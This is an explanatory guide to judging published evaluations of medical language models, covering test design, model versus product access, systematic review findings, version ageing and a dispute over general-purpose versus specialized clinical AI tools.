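# How to Judge Published Evaluations of Medical Language Models

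## What an evaluation of a medical language model consists of

An evaluation of a medical language model is a study that measures how well a language model performs a medical task, such as naming a diagnosis or answering a patient's question. Researchers have published thousands of these studies, most of them since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. Anyone who wants to know how good the answers are has to rely largely on published evaluations, which differ greatly in what they tested and how.

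### What a language model is, and what it does in medicine

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its core is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network and adjusts the parameters to make it better at predicting what comes next. Given "the chest pain spreads to the left", a trained network assigns a high probability to "arm" and almost none to "fridge". Developers then train the network further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it. To write an answer, the program picks a likely next word or piece of a word, adds it to the text and repeats.

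This has two consequences for testing. First, because the model usually picks words partly by chance, the same question can produce different answers, even a minute apart. Second, the model contains no list of medical facts that an inspector could read and correct, so the main way to find out how it will answer questions about drug doses is to ask it some.

Researchers set models a wide range of tasks. The simplest to score are exam questions, in which the model reads a short patient history and picks one of several printed answers. In a diagnostic task, the model has to name the likely conditions without a list of options. In triage, it advises how urgently someone needs care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Other studies have models answer patients' messages or draft the notes that a doctor would otherwise write after a visit. In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025)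 worked with 29 clinicians to identify 121 tasks in five categories, one of them administrative work such as assigning billing codes. When they tested nine models of the time, most scored between 0.74 and 0.85 (out of 1) on writing clinical notes and between 0.53 and 0.63 on administration. These figures are a rough guide at best, because newer models have since replaced those nine and the categories use different scoring rules. Still, they are a reason to check which tasks a model was good at when a paper calls it good at medicine.

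### The model and the product

Patients and doctors rarely use a model on its own. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) similarly defines the model as the trained parameters and the architecture (the layout of the network), and the system as the model plus everything around it. A product is a system in the form people use.

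A product can add a lot to the model it is built on. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026, lets users connect their medical records and fitness apps, keeps a separate memory of health conversations, and accepts standing instructions from the user. Chat products also put hidden instructions from the company, called the system prompt, before whatever the user types. AI Consult, a very different product used by clinics in Kenya, is built on OpenAI's GPT-4o (Michigan Public, 2026). Patients never see it. It checks the clinician's notes during the visit and raises an alert when a diagnosis or treatment looks doubtful. An exam score for GPT-4o doesn't measure whether those alerts come at the right moment or whether a busy clinician reads them.

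Researchers often bypass the product and reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send questions and collect answers in bulk. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this changes the answers, using 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical website. They put each question to GPT-5.3 three times, through the API, through ordinary ChatGPT and through ChatGPT Health. ChatGPT Health activated for only 42 of the 50 questions, because the others concerned someone else's health. Answers averaged 268 words through the API and 377 in ChatGPT. The model asked the user for more information in 54% of API answers, 76% of ChatGPT answers and 91% of ChatGPT Health answers. With the newer GPT-5.4, such requests were more common through the API (77%) than in ChatGPT (52%).

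The medical content differed much less between the API and ChatGPT. When Pu and colleagues repeated a question to GPT-5.3 through the same channel, the clinical concepts in its answers overlapped by 0.65 on average, where 1 means identical. Between the API and ChatGPT, the average overlap was 0.62. They did not score the answers for correctness, but the pattern suggests that API findings about which conditions a model mentions may apply reasonably well to the product, while findings about whether the chatbot asks for missing details may not.

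Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared the correctness of answers from the API and the chat window, using general tests rather than medical ones. Across seven systems from three companies, the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. Neither adding publicly circulated copies of the system prompts nor changing the settings reliably closed the gap. Companies do not generally disclose exactly which version of a model answers in the chat window, so some of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models.

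A product can also keep its name while the model underneath changes. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) dates the release of GPT-5.3 Instant to March 2026 and of GPT-5.5 Instant to May 2026, both for free users of ChatGPT. If a paper says only that it tested ChatGPT, readers can't tell which model it used, although the date of testing may narrow it down.

An evaluation can legitimately test either the underlying model or the public chatbot, provided its conclusion is about the one it tested. For example, *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* put 22 questions about vascular disease and surgery to five public chatbots and treated the 110 answers as a sample of what the public would have seen in that period. It makes no claim about what the underlying models can do.

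### The parts of an evaluation

Every evaluation has the same few parts, and a reader should know to ask about each one. The table gives an example of each from *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), which compared five models with Kenyan clinicians. A vignette is a short written patient case, usually one that a clinician or a model has invented for testing, and a rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer.

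| Part | The question it answers | In the study by Mwaniki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Which program, in which state, produced the answers? | GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma and o3 |
| Test cases | What problems did the model face? | 507 vignettes, a random sample from 5,107 |
| Prompt | What exactly did the model receive as input? | Open-ended questions, without answers to choose from |
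| Measure | Which number stands for good performance? | Average rating, and the probability of a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 |
| Grader and reference answer | Who decided whether an answer was good, and by what standard? | Panels of physicians, blinded, with a rubric covering 11 domains |
| Comparator | Good or bad compared with whom or what? | Kenyan clinicians, and the other models |
| Patient outcome | What happened to anyone's health? | Not part of the study |

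Outside exams, somebody has to create the reference answer, meaning the answer that counts as correct. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until all three agreed on how urgently each patient needed care. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. A letter to a patient may have no single correct text, so a grader applies a rubric or simply an opinion. In a growing number of studies, that grader is another language model.

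Most of these parts also appear in the checklist for researchers in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025). Its items include the model's version, the route of access, the date of each query, the full prompts, the reference standard and how the researchers chose the sample size. Readers can also use the checklist to spot missing information that only the research team could supply. Its developers say it is not a tool for appraising quality, and a study can satisfy the item on the reference standard by fully describing a poor one. The checklist also does not cover randomized trials or studies that follow patients over time, the designs most likely to fill the last row of the table.

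### Three claims that need different evidence

A score becomes a finding only when someone infers something from it. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) borrows a scheme from psychology that treats this inference as a separate part of a test. A psychological test has a subject, an ability the tester wants to measure, a set of items, a score, and an inference from the score to the ability. The inference can fail even when all the other parts are sound. In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

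Papers on medical models usually infer that the model knows medicine, that it performs a clinical task, or that the system makes care safer. They shift easily from one inference to another, sometimes within an abstract.

Saying that a model "knows" medicine means that it reliably answers medical questions correctly. The right evidence is its performance on a broad set of questions with settled answers, plus some assurance that the questions were not in its training data. Exam questions make knowledge easy to test and let researchers compare models on equal terms. Bedi and colleagues note that by 2025 the best models were correctly answering about 99% of the questions in MedQA, a widely used collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

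A paper is wrong to treat that score as proof that a model is fit to practise medicine. Examiners have spent decades studying how exam results relate to the later work of human doctors, and Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the same relation holds for language models. A student who passes has also spent years on wards, talking to patients and reading messy records. The exam can leave those skills untested because the rest of medical training covers them. A model has had no such training, so its exam score cannot show that it has those skills.

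A claim that the model performs a clinical task therefore needs a test of that task. The model should receive what a clinician would receive at that point, including gaps and irrelevant details, and should have to do the whole task. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 benchmarks, which are fixed, reusable sets of test items with a scoring rule. Leading models scored 84–90% on benchmarks of knowledge and 45–69% on benchmarks that imitate practice. The benchmarks differ in difficulty and in what a percentage means, so I would not read this as a drop of some 30 points in one ability. In a cleaner comparison, which the review cites from earlier work, diagnostic accuracy was 82% when the model read a finished vignette and 62.7% when it had to get the information through a conversation.

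No score for a model's answers can establish that a system makes care safer, because that claim is about people. Establishing it requires comparing care with the system to care without it and counting what went wrong in each. The experiment by Bean and colleagues shows how much better a model can do alone than people do when using it. Three models tested alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who used the same models on the same scenarios named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group who used whatever they normally would at home.

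*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) divides that fall of about 61 points into three parts. Replacing the doctors' tidy descriptions with patients' own wording accounted for 12 points, and moving from a single message to a conversation accounted for another 19. A better benchmark could have revealed both. The remaining 30 or so points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer, which no benchmark of model output can measure. These figures come from one experiment with models that are now old, and the 12 and the 19 depend on the order in which the changes are made. The participants were judging written scenarios and were not ill themselves, so even this study did not measure care.

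AI Consult is unusual in having evidence on patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support (2025)*, an early study of the tool in routine use, found that clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. A randomized trial with 9,691 patients followed. According to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for doctors, reviewers who did not know which clinicians had used the tool gave better ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of those who had. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI Consult and 2.0% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Failures were so rare that the trial cannot exclude a modest benefit or a modest harm. It supports the claim that the tool improves clinicians' decisions. It also found no serious adverse event linked to the tool, which is reassuring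 but does not show that care became safer.

### An invented but typical paper

Most published evaluations are far smaller than any of these. The following paper is invented, but its design is common in medical journals.

Two clinicians want to know whether patients can rely on a popular chatbot. They write 30 short cases, ranging from a sore throat to chest pain, and paste each one into the chatbot once, asking what the patient probably has and what the patient should do. Both then score every answer from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The average score is 4.5, and neither finds a harmful answer. No doctor answers the same cases for comparison, and no patient uses the chatbot. The clinicians conclude that the chatbot is "safe and accurate".

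## What reviews of thousands of studies found about their design

Systematic reviews show that much of the published literature resembles the invented paper above. In a systematic review, researchers search databases under fixed rules, keep every study that meets set criteria and record the same facts about each one.

*Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 519 studies that evaluated at least one language model in health care. The studies came from a search of two databases for work published between January 2022 and 19 February 2024. Only 5% of them, or about 26, used data from the care of real patients.

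*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, March 2026) is a much larger review that identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, 1,857 (40%) used simulated scenarios and 1,704 (37%) used exam-style tasks. Only 19 of the studies with real patient data were prospective randomized trials, in which researchers assign people to groups by chance and then follow what happens. At least a quarter of all the studies had samples smaller than 30, so the 30 cases in the invented paper are not unusually few.

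### What the studies asked and measured

Of the 519 studies Bedi and colleagues reviewed, 44.5% tested medical knowledge, for instance with licensing exam questions, and 19.5% tested diagnosis. One study had a model assign billing codes, and one had a model write prescriptions. Models answered questions in 84.2% of the studies, summarized text in 8.9% and held conversations in 3.3%. These early studies thus rarely tested administrative work, on which models did poorly in MedHELM.

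Accuracy was the main measure in 95.4% of the studies. Far fewer assessed fairness, bias or toxic language (15.8%) or practical deployment issues (4.6%). Only 1.2%, about six studies, examined calibration and uncertainty. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. Doctors need calibration because they cannot check every answer and must decide which ones to doubt.

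The balance was nearly the same in eye care. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 187 studies found in November 2024. It used the same list of measures, plus readability. Of the studies, 94.1% measured accuracy and 2.7% measured calibration. Exams were used in 21.9%, a smaller share than in the broader review, and the largest group (46%) had models answer medical queries. Three studies tested triage.

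Other reviews give much lower figures for accuracy because they count differently. For *A systematic review of large language model (LLM) evaluations in clinical medicine*, Shool, Adimi and colleagues (2025) searched the titles of papers in five databases on 15 January 2025. They accepted original research in any language but excluded conference papers and models that read images, which left 761 studies. They listed every measure in every study, and accuracy made up 419 of the 2,239 entries, or 19%. (The abstract gives 21.78%, which is the share among studies conducted only in English.) Under this method, a study that reports accuracy, readability and safety adds one accuracy entry and two others. Bedi and colleagues would have counted it as a study that measured accuracy. Shool and colleagues also kept each study's own wording, so "correctness" was counted separately from accuracy.

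### Why 5% and 23% can both be right

The two figures for real patient data are harder to reconcile. One possible reason is that the reviews cover different periods. Most of the papers in the larger review appeared after the smaller review's search ended. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) traced the field's growth in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, from 52 records in the first quarter of 2023 to 2,346 in the second quarter of 2026. If newer studies use patient records more often, a later review will find a higher share.

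Suppose the 4,609 studies included all of the earlier 519, and both reviews counted the same 26 as using real patient data. For the difference in period alone to explain the gap, 1,022 of the other 4,090 studies, or 25%, would have to use such data. The average share would have risen from 5% in studies up to February 2024 to 25% over the next 19 months. That is possible, but the jump is so large that the two teams probably also counted differently.

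One such difference between the reviews is their scope. Bedi and colleagues covered all of health care, while Chen and colleagues covered clinical medicine. The share of studies that use real patient data varies by field, from 24.1% in the ophthalmology review to 32% in *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a review of 31 studies. A review that includes many exam-based studies from medical education will have a lower share than either, even if research practice in each specialty stays the same.

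How a review defines real patient data matters at least as much. The earlier team counted "real patient care data" and the later one "real-world patient data". Neither phrase makes clear whether to count studies that use published case reports, vignettes rewritten from hospital records, or questions that patients posted on a website, like the 50 that Pu and colleagues put to ChatGPT. If 5 of 100 studies used original hospital records, 8 used published case reports and 10 used patients' online questions, a strict reviewer would report 5% and a lenient one 23%.

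Many papers are also too vague to classify under any definition. Zhang and colleagues read the full text of all 187 studies and could not tell where the data came from in 48 of them. The true share in ophthalmology could be anywhere from 24% to 50%, depending on where those 48 studies got their data.

### What the increase shows about progress

The number of studies with real patient data has almost certainly grown, if only because the total number of studies has grown so much. It is much less certain how far their share of the total has grown. Measuring that would require applying one definition to each year separately, but the figure of 1,048 covers almost four years combined.

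Even a real increase would be limited progress, because a study can use real patient data without testing the model in patient care. In a retrospective study, researchers give the model records of past care and compare its answers with the doctors' conclusions. This is a better test than an exam question, but nobody acts on the model's answers, so the study can't show whether clinicians would follow them or whether patients would benefit. Most of the infectious-disease studies with real patient data were retrospective. In ophthalmology, 45 studies used real patient data and only 4 tested a model in a working clinic.

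Studies with stronger designs have increased at about the same rate as the literature as a whole. Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined 11,628 PubMed records from January 2023 to June 2026 and classed 296 of them (2.5%) as "trial-grade": 84 randomized trials, 4 other clinical trials and 208 observational studies. The share peaked at 3.3% in the second quarter of 2025 and was back at 2.5% a year later. Because total output grew so fast, the number of trial-grade studies still rose from one in the first quarter of 2023 to almost 60 in the second quarter of 2026.

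The 2.5% is approximate. The total includes reviews and commentaries, which lowers the share, and PubMed's indexers sometimes omit or delay the label for a study's design. But an observational study may use only old records, so "trial-grade" overstates the design of some of the 208.

The 84 randomized trials found in PubMed are also consistent with the 19 in the review by Chen and colleagues. The PubMed search covered nine more months, when publication was at its peak. PubMed's randomized-trial label can also apply to experiments in which doctors or students work through written cases, while the 19 trials all come from studies that used real patient data.

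Trial-grade studies were especially scarce in some areas where a mistake could do a lot of damage. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 7 of 678 papers on agentic systems, which carry out several steps on their own, were trial-grade, as were 0.7% of papers on safety guardrails. The share was only 5.7% in high-impact general medical journals, so looking in famous journals is little help in finding these studies.

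### Nearly all the evidence concerns general-purpose models

These studies rarely test models built for medicine. Shool and colleagues counted 1,534 model tests in their 761 studies, with a study that compared three models counting as three tests. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT accounted for 1,435 of the tests (93.55%) and medical models for 99 (6.45%). The line between the two is debatable. For example, the team classified BioBERT, an older model trained on biomedical papers, as general-purpose. Counting its seven tests as medical would raise the medical share only to 6.9%.

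Bin Tareaf and colleagues found even fewer medical models. They searched titles and abstracts for model names, and medical models made up 1.6% of mentions overall and at most 2.6% in any quarter. OpenAI supplied about two-thirds of the models in the review by Chen and colleagues.

Convenience probably explains part of this, since anyone can open a chatbot in a browser, whereas many medical models have to run on the researchers' own computers. The ophthalmology review is consistent with this. Open-source models, which researchers can download and modify, appeared in 17 of the 22 studies that adapted a model or built something around it, but in only 8 of the 165 that tested an existing model without changing it.

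Because of this imbalance, readers can learn a good deal about popular chatbots from the literature but very little about specialized medical models. The imbalance is not evidence that general-purpose models are better at medicine.

### Missing tests of privacy and security

*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) reported the most extreme counts. It sorted the measures in 247 studies under headings from the Japanese government's AI Guidelines for Business. Two studies (0.8%) measured privacy protection and none measured security. A privacy test might check whether a model reveals details from one patient's record to another user. A security test might check whether an outsider can deliberately make the model reveal such details.

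These numbers show what the studies reported, not how the models performed. A model that nobody has tested for leaks may leak often, rarely or never, and the 245 studies without a privacy measure give no way to tell. Matsuoka and colleagues therefore describe their finding as a gap in reporting, not as demonstrated poor performance. Likewise, if 247 studies mention no security failure, that isn't evidence that the models are secure, because none of the studies looked for one.

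The counts are also low partly because the team kept only studies with numerical results that they could score. A hospital lawyer who reads a supplier's contract, or an engineer who traces where patient data are stored, may learn a lot about privacy without producing a score. *Considerations for Patient Privacy of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a broader review, covered 464 studies up to July 2025, more than half of them from 2025. Not all of those studies necessarily measured privacy, but their inclusion suggests that researchers discuss the subject outside the usual tests of accuracy.

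The 247 studies evidently came from the same pool that Shool and colleagues used, since the search date and every count down to 761 studies match in the two reviews. Both reviews report a heavy emphasis on accuracy, but because of this overlap, the second does little to confirm the first.

The safety review's encouraging figure for fairness is also doubtful. The review lists 93 studies (37.7%) under fairness and inclusiveness, more than twice the share that Bedi and colleagues found for fairness, bias and toxicity. But its keywords for this heading include "comprehensive" and "concise", so a study that rated whether answers covered every treatment option could count as a study of fairness. Matsuoka and colleagues take the low average score under this heading, 0.58 out of 1, as a sign that models struggle to give equitable answers, but the score may be low partly because some answers were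 too long or left something out.

### How the reviewers sorted the papers

The reviews are themselves measurements, and the teams made them in very different ways.

| Review | End of search | Papers | How the team sorted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues | February 2024 | 519 | Three reviewers, using keyword searches |
| Zhang and colleagues | November 2024 | 187 | Two reviewers, working separately from the full text |
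| Shool and colleagues | January 2025 | 761 | Reviewers answered 11 set questions about each study |
| Matsuoka and colleagues | January 2025 | 247 | GPT-5 mini and a table of keywords |
| Chen and colleagues | September 2025 | 4,609 | With the help of language models |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | June 2026 | 11,628 | Fixed text patterns and PubMed's own labels |

Chen and colleagues used language models to sort the papers because there were too many to do by hand. Their abstract gives neither an error rate for the sorting nor a definition of real patient data, so anyone who wants to build on the 23% should look for both in the full paper. Errors can matter a great deal when most papers belong in the other groups. If the sorting recognized 95% of the studies with real patient data but also wrongly put 10% of the others in that group, a count of 1,048 would correspond to only about 690 actual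 studies with real patient data, or 15%. These error rates are invented, but even they would leave the share at three times the earlier 5%. The share would fall to 5% only if the sorting had wrongly included almost a fifth of the other papers.

The three groups add up to 4,609, so each study went into only one of them. But some studies fit more than one group. An exam question often describes an invented patient, which makes it a simulated scenario too, and a team may test a model on both exam questions and hospital records. The percentages therefore depend on the rule for assigning such studies to a group.

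Matsuoka and colleagues reported a weak check on their sorting. They compared the heading assigned to each result with the heading that the measure's name implied, and the two agreed for 98.9% of 3,646 results. This shows that the procedure followed its rules, but not that the rules were right, because no person independently sorted a sample for comparison. If the rules put "concise" under fairness, the check counts every such placement as a success.

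Bin Tareaf and colleagues used text patterns rather than language models to identify the models named in each paper. The patterns give the same result on every run, but they miss any model that a paper names only in its methods section. They also produce false matches, since a name like Gemini can refer to a clinical trial as well as to Google's model. In an audit of the eleven most ambiguous names, 9.9% of the matches looked suspect, equal to 2% of all records.

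Zhang and colleagues used the most convincing procedure, which was also the slowest. They had two people extract the data separately, used a short program to list every disagreement, and settled each one by discussion. This is feasible for 187 papers but hardly feasible for 11,628.

Even after careful sorting, the scores cannot be meaningfully averaged. When Zhang and colleagues pooled 28 evaluations of diagnosis from 17 studies, the overall accuracy was 59.4%, but about 94.5% of the variation between results reflected differences between the evaluations rather than chance. GPT-3.5 scored higher than its successor, GPT-4, most likely because the two models were tested on different cases by different graders. The same caution applies to Chen and colleagues' finding that models beat humans in 33% of 1,046 comparisons, because the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how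 much training the humans had.

All of these searches also ended before the newest models appeared. The first ended three months before OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult. The count of 19 randomized trials leaves out the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which came out later. Readers can therefore learn little from these reviews about how well current models perform. The counts of study designs should stay useful for longer, because researchers' habits change more slowly than the models do.

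## Which model was tested, and whether the result carries over

An evaluator first has to choose which model or models to test. One is enough when someone has to decide about that model. A clinic thinking of buying AI Consult needs to know how GPT-4o performs inside it, and a ranking of ten other models would help little. Testing one model also leaves more money for other things, such as more questions. If a team can pay doctors for 1,800 ratings and wants three per answer, it can afford 100 questions with six models or 600 with one.

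A study of one model cannot support a conclusion about "language models", because a better model might have succeeded where it failed, or a cheaper one failed where it succeeded. Many papers draw that conclusion anyway. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used a language model to sort 18,574 evaluations from medicine and four other fields, and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts presented their conclusions as findings about AI in general. Testing several models on the same cases at least shows whether the result depends on the model. But five popular chatbots are not a random sample of all models, so "all five missed the diagnosis" is a safer conclusion than "language models miss the diagnosis".

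The evaluator also has to choose between a fixed version of the model and a consumer product. Companies offer fixed versions, called snapshots, through the API, often with a date in the name, such as GPT-5.2-2025-12-11. Another team can put the same questions to the same snapshot until the company retires it. A consumer product such as ChatGPT is better for finding out what the public is being told, but another team may be unable to repeat the test after the next update. In 24 of the 30 studies reviewed in *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, researchers chose the consumer product, using the models on their official websites. Only 18 of the 30 studies gave a version or a date of access.

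### Mostly ChatGPT, and often an unknown version of it

OpenAI's models made up 65.7% of the models in the review by Chen and colleagues, and Google's Gemini and its predecessor Bard made up 13.1%. Early studies concentrated even more on OpenAI's models. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 studies found in October 2023, and 135 of them tested ChatGPT. In *Applications of large language models in cardiovascular disease*, 32 studies (91%) tested ChatGPT, and 21 of those used only version 3.5.

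The concentration has fallen. Bin Tareaf and colleagues counted mentions of model names, treating GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as separate families. The most-named family had 72.0% of mentions in early 2023 and 25.3% in mid-2026, while the number of families rose from 5 to 37. OpenAI's two-thirds share combines almost four years, so it probably overstates the company's share in recent papers.

Only 16 of the 137 teams in the review by Huo and colleagues explained their choice of model. Eight were following up an earlier study, four cited location or availability, and four cited whether the model was open or closed.

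Studies often don't make clear which model they tested. Huo and colleagues report that 136 of 137 studies (99.3%) assessed closed models, which outsiders cannot download or inspect, and did not give enough information to identify them. Only one study fully described the version, and 36 described none of the model's characteristics. An audit by Ko and colleagues, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, found a much higher figure: 96.9% of 159 papers on medical language models gave the model version. Those papers came from leading journals and some were newer, but the difference probably has more to do with the standard applied, since a paper that says "GPT-4" names a version without fully describing it.

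"GPT-4" is too vague a name for the model tested because OpenAI released several snapshots under it, and "ChatGPT" alone is vaguer still. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026), a letter about a review of mental health studies, cites an experiment in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 snapshots. *Authors' Reply* (Johnson, Leung and Chan, 2026) accepts Zhang's point and describes the review's combined result for GPT-4 as an average over several related models, not the performance of one stable model.

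### From test to publication

Most results are about a model that is already old when they are published. *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* is an example, even though it tested the newest free models available.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI makes GPT-4o available to free users of ChatGPT |
| October 2024 | The team plans a study of ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot |
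| Early 2025 | DeepSeek and Grok-3 attract wide interest and the team adds them; ChatGPT still runs on GPT-4o |
| March 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant to free users |
| April 2026 | The study appears |
| May 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant to free users |

GPT-4o was almost two years old when the study came out. By late 2026 the strongest public models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, none of which existed when the team ran the study.

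Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured the gap between the release of the newest model named in a paper and the paper's publication, across the literature. The average gap rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026. Researchers moved to newer models, but this offset only 56% of the ageing that would have occurred had they kept testing the same mix. The median gap was 3 months for preprints and 21 months for randomized trials, so the strongest type of evidence concerned some of the oldest models.

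Of the 58 randomized trials that named a model in the title or abstract, 36 (62%) used a family that its developer had stopped updating. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this to the choice of model and not the time that trials take, because trials of families still in development showed no extra delay, but the data do not support that conclusion. The measure assumes that a study naming GPT-4 used the latest GPT-4 release available at publication, so it leaves out any time the team spent recruiting patients. A team that began a trial in 2023 could also easily have chosen GPT-3.5 because it was in common use, and OpenAI could have stopped updating that family before the results appeared.

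Some models are already behind on the day of the test, which adds to the problem of publication delay. Gringras and Salahshoor used a general capability index to compare each tested model with the best one available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much later Claude Opus 4.5. However, most papers gave no test date, so they had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave one, the median gap was only 3.52 points. A gap can also arise without any delay, when a team tests a cheap model such as GPT-4o mini although the full GPT-4o is available.

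### What an old result says about a newer model

An old result most likely understates what a newer model can do, since scores on fixed medical tests have generally risen. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash was more accurate on MedHELM than Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to an earlier version of the five-chatbot study. But an update can make a model worse at something. GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers fell within three months, and Zhang mentions shifts on US medical licensing questions too.

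A model update can change behaviour in opposite directions depending on how the model is accessed. In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, requests for more information were more common with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.3 through the API, but less common in ChatGPT.

The age of a model matters less for some findings than for others. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) criticizes the experiment by Bean and colleagues, in which members of the public consulted a chatbot, for using GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ when ChatGPT already ran on GPT-5.2. That is a good reason not to quote the experiment's accuracy figures as current, but a weaker reason to dismiss its finding that people using a model did far worse than the model alone, because part of the accuracy was lost after the model had answered. A newer model might give clear enough explanations to close that gap,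 but only a new experiment with people could show this.

### General-purpose models against specialized tools

Hospitals also have to choose between general-purpose models and products built for doctors. Two of these products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, look up medical sources and use a language model to write an answer. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) compared them with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and started a public quarrel.

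The team used three tests. The first was a random sample of 500 MedQA exam questions. The second was 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The third was 100 questions that clinicians at the NYU Langone hospital system had asked its internal GPT assistant during routine care. The third test also included the AI Overview from Google's search results. Three doctors from a group of twelve rated each answer in this test from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it. The first two columns of scores come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

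| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Clinicians' questions (average rating out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general-purpose models scored higher on every test, but the first two tests, MedQA and HealthBench, are weak evidence. Claude beat OpenEvidence on MedQA by 3 questions out of 500. On HealthBench, the three general-purpose models graded all the answers, including their own. Both test sets are public and may have been in the models' training data.

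The team also tested the products at different times. It put the MedQA and HealthBench questions to the specialized tools between September and November 2025. It submitted the paper in December with results for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then replaced those during peer review with results for models it tested in February 2026. It did not update the specialized tools' scores. Part of the gap on these two tests may therefore reflect several months of progress rather than the difference between general and specialized products.

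The doctors' ratings are better evidence, and Vishwanath and colleagues treat them as their main result. All six systems answered in February 2026, and the questions had never been public. The twelve doctors often disagreed on individual answers (agreement beyond chance was only 0.10 to 0.20, where 1 is perfect), but all of them ranked the general-purpose models above the specialized tools. The systems did not differ significantly in harmful content or invented facts.

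One peer reviewer objected that the team in this test used the general-purpose models through the API and the specialized tools through a browser. It had to, because the specialized tools offered no API, but hidden instructions and length limits may have affected those tools' answers. UpToDate Expert AI also refused 19% of the questions. If each refusal counted as 1 out of 4, its actual answers averaged about 3.7, level with Gemini's. A doctor who needs an answer may reasonably count a refusal as a failure, but refusing often is a different problem from answering badly.

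The companies objected more forcefully, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026). UpToDate criticized the small sample, which nobody can reproduce because the team published only some of the questions. OpenEvidence asked for a retraction and alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had wanted access to its system to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, who led the research, replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as the rules required.

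A later preprint found the opposite, that OpenEvidence did better than the general-purpose models. Spichak notes that OpenEvidence helped develop the study and collect its data, and paid the doctors who rated the answers. The questions came from doctors using OpenEvidence, just as the NYU questions came from clinicians using a GPT assistant. People learn what a tool is good at and choose their questions accordingly, so each study may have favoured the kind of system whose users supplied its questions. A fairer test would draw questions from users of both kinds of system, or from doctors who had not yet chosen a tool.

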